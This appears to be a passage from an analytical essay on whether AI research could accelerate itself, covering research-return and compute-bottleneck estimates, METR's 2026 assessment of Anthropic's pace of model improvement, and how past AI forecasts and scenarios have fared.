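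Davidson considers the effect small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for compute to grow much. But even in this example the growth rate, and therefore r, falls by 24%. That would lower Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision to just under 1, while their estimate for language models would still be about 1.4. The published estimates of r also rest on trends over many years rather than on companies' private measurements, so Davidson's argument doesn't fully apply to them.

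Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and Transformers provides a check with real algorithms. The gain was 77-fold at 2017's scale and 352-fold at 2023's. A developer whose chips had stayed fixed since 2017 would have kept only the 77-fold gain, which is 74% of the larger one in orders of magnitude, so the correction is again about a quarter. Discarding every gain that depends on scale would be a much larger correction, leaving software improving only 9% a year and r at about 0.1.

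Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises a second difficulty, which comes from scale. If the best ideas improve results only in large training runs, AI researchers with small experiment budgets may not be able to recognise them. This affects how much compute future research needs, but not estimates of past progress.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

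The calculations so far assume that AI researchers need no chips except the ones they run on. Real research also uses chips for experiments. If the stock of chips is fixed, the number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold while the compute for experiments stayed the same.

Ho and Whitfill estimated the effect from what companies spend. They guessed that about two thirds of research money goes on compute and one third on people, and used these shares as exponents:

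research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

If the number of AI researchers doubles and compute doesn't change, research effort rises by only 26%. Acceleration then requires r/3 to be above 1, but none of the central estimates of r is above 3. Ho and Whitfill also applied the formula to OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Each year, its spending on compute grew 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while software improved about threefold. Those figures give an r of about 0.96 before dividing by three.

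These exponents assume an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the condition for any elasticity σ:

- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and acceleration requires r above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, acceleration requires r multiplied by labour's share to be above 1.
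- If σ is below 1, acceleration requires new ideas to become easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is implausible, because a fixed staff of people could then produce an explosion without any automation.

An elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out a large speed-up. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times faster when σ is about 0.83. The same constant-elasticity formula, with equal weight on compute and labour, gives a ceiling of about threefold at a σ of 0.61 and twofold at 0.5. Progress at the ceiling would slow as ideas became harder to find, but a 30-fold speed-up lasting a few months would still deliver many years' worth of progress at today's pace.

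### Opposite answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will shift strongly towards compute. The size of that shift gives σ. In the version of the model that counts raw compute, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. In the version that counts experiments as large as the company's biggest training run, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

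A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of a FLOP, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2. Now suppose the company's largest training run also grows 100-fold over the same period. The number of frontier-sized experiments per employee is then unchanged, even though each one costs ten times as much relative to wages, so σ is 0. The two values differ only because the first calculation counts compute in FLOPs and the second counts it in frontier-sized experiments.

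The choice between them depends on whether researchers can learn what works at the frontier from much smaller runs. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would let AI researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This doesn't help in the frontier version, because better algorithms improve the large training runs equally, and the ratio between the two stays the same. Getting better at predicting large runs from small ones would help. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions but treat researchers' skill at them as fixed, and AI might improve it. Scaling laws already make part of this prediction possible, since Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams fitted theirs to runs much smaller than the models developers later built.

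Both estimates are fragile, especially the one for frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has a lower figure for the share of OpenAI's spending that went to final training runs that year, which suggests that research compute was higher relative to training compute. At Anthropic, total compute has grown quickly while most training runs have stayed modest, so the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run has probably been rising.

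The raw-compute estimate also has a weak point. Whitfill and Wu say their results look similar in every variation they tried, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That is below 1, the threshold under which an explosion is implausible. The current evidence can't settle whether compute would stop the loop, and more statistics of this kind on four companies probably won't either.

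### More researchers or better ones

An r above 1 means that the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to keep research accelerating, but progress may depend on more than their number. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill make a similar point about infinitely many copies of GPT-2.

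Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, an AI workforce of fixed size is spread over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and its speed depends on the slower one.

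Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, r is the logarithm of annual efficiency growth divided by the logarithm of annual growth in research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of their logarithms is 1.07.

The version for capability takes more steps:

1. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Following Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, Tadepalli credits 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute.
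2. Among the tasks that METR timed people on, longer tasks hold progressively less of the total working time. From the shape of that decline, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.
3. Together these shrink the human share of research by about 69% a year. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti's historical rate for the whole economy is roughly 2%.
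4. With an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, the limit that people's tasks place on total research rises about 20-fold a year.
5. Dividing the logarithm of that rise by the growth of research staff gives 3.45.

Both conditions hold at these central values, but the efficiency condition is only barely met. Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random to estimate how often both would hold.

| Outcome | Share of simulated cases |
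|---|---|
| Both improve fast enough, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen. The more robust result is that efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of cases.

The capability figure is uncertain. The 60% in step 2 comes from only 15 timed tasks, the ones that take people more than four hours. When Tadepalli included every task longer than one hour, the 60% fell to about 30%, which lowers the capability figure from 3.45 to about 1.4. If the elasticity were also 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the capability figure would be about 0.7, and capability would fail. Ranking research tasks by length also ignores other reasons a task can be hard.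 Models still struggle to design useful AI evaluations, for example, and a longer horizon on tasks that a program can grade may not change that. The estimate could also be too low, because the model treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only a more efficient researcher.

The efficiency figure depends on several choices. A sixth of its weight comes from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that improvements unrelated to scale add 9% a year. That estimate is too low for this purpose if a developer keeps most of the Transformer's gain on fixed chips. Leaving it out would raise the ratio from 1.07 to about 1.26. Counting compute for experiments as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, would instead lower the ratio to 0.8.

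Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experiments. If Ho and Whitfill's exponents are right, an explosion would require efficiency returns above 3, which would cut the share of simulated cases with an explosion from 49% to at most 2.5%. This omission therefore matters more than the uncertainty in any of the six inputs.

### The most useful measurement

The rate of efficiency progress is the most valuable thing to know in Tadepalli's model, and the case for measuring it first also holds outside the model. The most informative measurement would combine Tadepalli's definition with Davidson's correction. A frontier company would train a model with this year's methods and last year's amount of compute, then compare the cost of running it with the cost of getting the same work from last year's model.

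If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year and software efficiency improves more slowly than that, software cannot sustain its own acceleration, even if experiments need no extra chips. With Ho and Whitfill's exponents and growth rates, an explosion would need efficiency to improve about 30-fold a year. Most estimates of software progress at the frontier lie between 2.5- and 10-fold. For rates between 2.4- and 30-fold, whether software could sustain its own acceleration depends on how well AI researchers could manage without more compute for experiments.

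Ho and Whitfill propose testing that directly by giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They concede that checking the results at frontier scale would take a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring companies to report how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

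## How much AI already speeds up AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI that does all the research. In late 2026, people at AI companies still choose the research questions and decide which models to scale up, but AI does a growing part of the work in between. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress is with this help than without it. Nobody can observe the progress that would have happened without AI, so every estimate relies on a comparison with the past or on assumptions about how research works.

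### From faster coding to faster progress

People use "speed-up" for four quantities, which can differ several-fold within one company:

- The coding speed-up is how much faster developers produce code.
- The engineering speed-up also covers deciding what to build, designing it and coordinating with colleagues.
- The labour speed-up covers everything researchers do, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.
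- The overall speed-up is how much faster the AI models themselves improve.

Ryan Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that at the start of April 2026, AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year, but made AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The 1.6 means that engineers would be indifferent between having AI tools and working 1.6 times as fast without them. Their current work would take an estimated 3 to 20 times as long without AI. This ratio is much higher because people now choose tasks that AI is good at, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

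Greenblatt gives three reasons why the 1.6 shrinks. Engineering is only part of researchers' work. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, because researchers also need compute for experiments. And algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but Kwa quotes a rule of Greenblatt's in which research output rises as the 0.55th power of the labour speed-up. Combining the two gives

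overall speed-up = 1 + 0.7 × (L^0.55 − 1)

where L is the labour speed-up and 0.7 is the middle of the range for algorithms. Suppose engineering is 80% of research labour and its elasticity of substitution with the rest is 1. Then L is 1.6^0.8, or 1.46, algorithms improve 1.23 times as fast, and overall progress goes 1.16 times as fast. If engineering is only half of the labour, the answer is 1.10. Greenblatt's figures therefore imply either that engineering is most of the job or that AI also helps with the rest.

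Kwa estimated a higher labour speed-up, starting from the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor at Anthropic. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, this rise implies that they now get about 2.8 times as much done. The result stays between 2.6 and 3.1 for any elasticity from 0.3 to 3, because a lower elasticity implies a larger coding speed-up, which frees more time for other work. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. By the formula above, a 2.5-fold labour speed-up makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

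The estimate assumes that the extra code is useful. Kwa says people at METR now produce a lot of code they would never have written by hand, and in one case redid a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. In a METR (2026) survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times.

Forecasters disagree widely about how large a labour speed-up it would take to double overall progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt puts it at about 5 times, which is also what the formula gives, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40-fold.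 Greenblatt thought a 40-fold labour speed-up would much more than double progress, and the formula gives an increase of more than five times.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tested these estimates by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

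The main published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the speedup to be about 2 times, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

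The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the combined figure misleading. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

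According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with the large model Claude Mythos, and otherwise followed the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, supported that view by scoring about where the old trend predicted. Including unreleased models makes the argument much harder to defend. The estimates have also risen, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, to 1.9.

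METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone gave a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

Scores alone can't show that automated research caused a speedup. Growth on the public index had already almost doubled in spring 2024, when AI was doing little research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and credited it to reasoning models. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace without automated research, and outsiders can't tell whether something similar happened at Anthropic.

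METR may have been able to tell how much AI speeds up AI research, but much of its reasoning is missing from the public report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's contribution.

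The 1.9 is a measurement with wide error bars, while the 80% is the judgement of informed people whose evidence outsiders cannot check.

### Just under two, or about two

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI rather than to compute. In April, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Mythos Preview that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

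In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

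METR is right about the wording, because no method described so far can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's own range runs from 1.1 to 2.9. The threshold is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the overall figure, which is close to 2, or to the share that METR credits to AI, which is about 1.7. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

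METR (2026) had raised a more general problem in May, when its review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the report's argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation, which its own staff reported six months later.

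### How much of the research AI does

Companies have also begun to publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic's index, one of the three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, grades tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work logs, messages and documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. One copy of Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and another graded how much of it was automated.

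By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is the grade just below full autonomy, which no task had reached. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work.

The speed of this rise is striking, but the scale may exaggerate it. A small gain in a model's reliability can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months. Claude also graded itself, and drawing the tasks from July's work gives more weight to tasks staff had started doing because AI made them easy.

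OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Jungco's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers ran 3.1 days of agent work for every day they worked themselves. If a day of agent work were worth as much as a day of a person's work, this would multiply total research labor by 4.1, but with Davidson's exponent of 0.7 for duplicated effort, research would be 2.7 times as fast. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with such measures.

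In November, OpenAI published more figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), including agent use, researchers' time and its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about three quarters of the time at complex inference code, which makes finished models run efficiently. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of agent compute a day. The average success rate is a poor measure of the speed-up, because the tasks agents fail at still take people's time.

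### What the models implied for this stage

Anthropic's index, which puts Claude's share of research tasks at 26%, allows a rough test of Davidson's takeoff model. In the model, automating that share multiplies research output by 1.35 to 2.5. The formula for overall progress converts this to a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.5, below the 1.7 that METR attributes to AI. To reach 1.7, researchers would need a labour speed-up of about 3.6. If Claude's 26% took them no time, they would have to do the other 74% about 2.7 times as fast. This 2.7-fold gain is close to the threefold gain in speed that people reported in METR's survey, but above their estimates of the gain in value.

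The model's automation curve also looks too gradual. In Davidson's best-guess settings, AI needs about 100 times more effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%. That takes nearly two years at the 10.7-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's data, and about one year at twice that pace. Claude went from leading under 1% of Anthropic's AI research to leading 26% in six months. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because Davidson counts the tasks AI could do and Anthropic counts the work it does. For example, Crox's 2025 re-run assumed that the models of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research, but Claude was leading less than 1% of Anthropic's more than a year later. Some of Claude's rise must therefore come from staff catching up with abilities that models already had.

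Bottleneck models correctly predicted that constraints would move. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude wrote most of the code, which the company called a textbook case of Amdahl's law. But METR's estimate is so large that it is hard to reconcile with a model in which AI speeds up only coding. If coding was half of research labour, making it instant would speed up labour at most fourfold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and at most twofold if coding and other work are needed in fixed proportions. A labour speed-up of 3.6 is close to the first limit and well above the second. Either AI now helps a great deal with work other than coding, or METR has overestimated the acceleration or how much AI contributed to it.

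People who estimated overall progress from individual tasks expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Greenblatt had forecast an overall speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt's April figure could still have been right for April, since METR thinks other factors mattered more at the start of the period and AI more at the end.

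### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) inferred the labour speed-up behind a doubling of overall progress. She had not worked on the assessment or seen its redacted parts.

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. They would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
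2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, she thought, it might need to be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker than it looks, partly because self-reports can be wrong. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The second step of the calculation also depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well. If labour counts for only a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, the step gives 8 to 27.

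Cotra then considered what happens if the acceleration compounds because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. She wrote that the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A simple equation can produce a date that close. Suppose the pace rose continuously from its old level to *v* times that level over the year ending in October 2026, and that every further doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. If *v* is 2, the next doubling takes six months, the one after it takes three months, and so on, so the pace becomes infinite in October 2027. In general, it becomes infinite 1/(*v* − 1) years after October 2026. Applying this formula to METR's estimates gives very different dates.

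| METR's estimate of the pace | *v* | Years until the equation gives infinite speed |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Ends of its 95% interval | 1.5 and 2.8 | 2.0 and 0.6 |
| Lowest and highest under other choices | 1.1 and 2.9 | 10 and 0.5 |
| All developers together | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The dates are fragile even if the equation is right, and the equation is the less certain part. If each doubling of the pace takes 1.5 times as much progress as the one before, a *v* of 2 leaves three years before the pace becomes infinite, instead of one. If each takes twice as much, the pace only doubles every year and never becomes infinite. Whether full automation would lead to an explosion depends on the same uncertain returns to research effort, and the need for compute to run experiments could slow the loop in both cases.

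The data also can't show that the pace is still rising. METR's 1.9 is an average over a year, so it fits a steady climb and a single jump early in 2026 followed by constant growth equally well. A single jump would mean two years of progress a year and no explosion. The estimates rose from 1.5 to 1.9, which slightly favours a steady climb, but they cover only a few models and did not all use the same ones.

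Another reason for doubt is that the index consists of well-specified tasks with answers that a program can check. METR says the link between these scores and broader ability is uncertain. It also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If judgement about what to investigate improves more slowly than benchmark scores, it will limit how fast the loop runs. Tuning models to the benchmarks would also inflate recent gains. However, some of the index's benchmarks are nearly saturated, which would hide gains and make the measured pace slower than the true one.

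Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the best evidence for taking the extrapolation seriously, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

All of this concerns only Anthropic. Greenblatt expected Anthropic to be getting more help from AI than OpenAI, and OpenAI substantially more than Google DeepMind, because Anthropic's internal models were better at engineering and its staff had adapted to them faster. If so, Anthropic's pace is a poor guide to the industry's, though it could still determine when the first company automates its research.

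## How models compare with written scenarios and expert forecasts

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which surprised the people who build detailed models of AI research. That counts against their models, but how much depends on whether people using other forecasting methods did better.

### Skill and its baseline

Forecasting skill is the share of a simpler forecast's error that a better forecast removes:

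skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a month's revenue times twelve) at the end of 2025. The survey gave them a current figure of $4.7 billion. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Measured on a logarithmic scale against a baseline of no change, the median forecast scores 0.66. But Todd's calculations put revenue growth in 2024 at 3.2-fold, and assuming the same growth again gives a baseline of $15 billion, against which the forecast scores only 0.09.

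Many quantities in AI grow severalfold a year, so "no change" is too weak a baseline, and a model should get credit only if it predicts better than a trend line. But a trend line can't give a date for an event that has never happened, such as full automation, unless someone also chooses a threshold for it. For those dates, the main alternatives to models are written scenarios and expert judgement.

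A few results are weak evidence of how a model compares with any baseline. It takes about 90 independent questions to tell whether a forecaster's predictions come true 70% or 60% of the time.

### AI 2027 at two thirds of its own pace

AI 2027 describes the next few years of AI in dated episodes, with a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. It converted each numerical prediction into a pace of progress relative to the scenario. If a benchmark took twelve months to reach a level it was predicted to reach in eight, its pace was 67%.

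Their headline figure was about 65%. Weighting predictions equally instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. They preferred the lower figure, explaining that most of their uncertainty is about how much ability a given amount of compute produces, and data-centre construction is weak evidence of that.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was too generous. By the scenario team's own estimate, AI was giving researchers only 17% of the predicted speed-up, and benchmark scores and data centres were raising the average. This is a serious objection because everything later in the scenario depends on that speed-up. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast.

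By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of that rise may come from changes to the list of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and left out China's compute for lack of data. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes the two grades hard to compare. The largest miss was public concern about AI, which had barely moved in the poll they had chosen. The Chinese government also had not merged its companies' AI projects, although it does so by mid-2026 in the scenario.

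In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's later report as an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. So within a year, they went from judging reality far behind the scenario on its most important quantity to judging it well ahead. The two assessments used different methods, and the lead would shrink if the true figure were near the bottom of METR's range.

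It is also unclear which forecast *AI 2027* should be graded on. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, that median had slipped to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, that other team members had later medians, and that readers might treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast case. If so, the team expected reality to be slower about four times out of five, and should have expected a pace of roughly 65%. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* argues that the elaborate modelling appendices gave the story an authority that this weaker claim didn't have.

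### Two older scenarios

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and describes each year up to 2026. Clara Collier, an editor at the magazine *Asterisk*, reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026).

Several of Kokotajlo's predictions were impressively accurate. He predicted training runs costing over $100 million by 2023 and American restrictions on chip exports to China, though he expected the restrictions in 2024 and they came in 2022. For 2025, he wrote that making models bigger would no longer be the exciting thing, and that developers would instead run them for longer, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating copies, before they answered. This closely resembles reasoning models and agents. He also predicted that AI would not yet have raised economic growth by 2026, which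 fits the productivity figures.

Kokotajlo was wrong about politics. His essay predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would split Americans into groups using separate technology by 2026, and he now says he basically missed there. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, when it got worse, and overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He expected agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

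The essay is not fully independent of the analytical models, because Kokotajlo had been reading Cotra's work and extended her trends to get his figures for model size. He added the consequences by working out the obvious next step once developers had a model that predicted text well, and then the step after that. Cotra's equations don't include chatbots or agents. However, Kokotajlo admits that many of his predictions, including the one about chip factories, were too vague to score.

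*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race between the United States and China. In March 2026 a forum user published a scorecard of its predictions. Claude did the substantive analysis, and Google's Gemini criticised the drafts. The user called revenue the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure so far was $60 billion. After a commenter pointed out that the gap was less than a factor of two and that months remained, the user softened the wording. At the eightfold yearly growth that Todd measured in early 2026, $60 billion in March would become $100 billion in June.

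A second reader built a scorecard that updates as evidence arrives. The reader listed capability, scaling and capital spending as on track, and AGI by 2027 and a government-run AI project as still open. The reader marked only one prediction wrong, that openly downloadable models would fall behind, because the best Chinese ones were only three to six months back. Another commenter considered the arms race central to the essay, saw no sign of one, and thought the first scorecard had given it too little weight. The maker of that scorecard then added a section on China. A grade for a 165-page essay depends heavily on which claims the grader considers central.

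### Dates that moved out and came back

The AI Futures Project publishes its dates often enough for outsiders to follow them.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
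| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 | Automated coder in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher must pass the same test against all the company's researchers, which is harder, so the change in the last row is bigger than it looks. In August, even Kokotajlo had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

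The AI Futures Project's spring revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reversed the direction of the previous year's revisions. In the August revision, the forecasters used a new equation instead of extrapolating METR's time horizons. They took the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracted one, and assumed that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central values were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that Anthropic's staff surveys imply, the date is November 2027. Also starting from the fourfold speed-up that the staff reported gives about May 2027, a year earlier than Kokotajlo's central values do.

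Large swings don't by themselves discredit a model. A forecaster whose median is 2030 shouldn't expect it to be 2028 next year, or the median should already be 2028. Revisions should therefore be unpredictable, but they can still be large. An author's reply on the AI Futures Project blog makes a similar point about the width of a forecast, which should shrink on average as data arrive but could easily grow. The swing in November looks worse by the standard that revisions should be unpredictable. Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who revised their dates were correcting an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

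In December 2025 the forecast for automated coding moved three to five years later, and the forecasters said this was due more to rebuilding the model than to new evidence. They had expressed their uncertainty by varying the model's inputs, but this left out uncertainty about the choice of equations, which alone could shift the forecast by several years.

The forecast changed in November because of new evidence. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7 speed-up by that month. If METR is right, that one result favours a rival forecaster who had given it a 30% chance over the model by at least 7 to 1. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations in which the speed-up had reached 1.7, and the median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those was February 2027. That date comes from the least plausible few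 per cent of the model's simulations, which nobody had much reason to calibrate. The date moved later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

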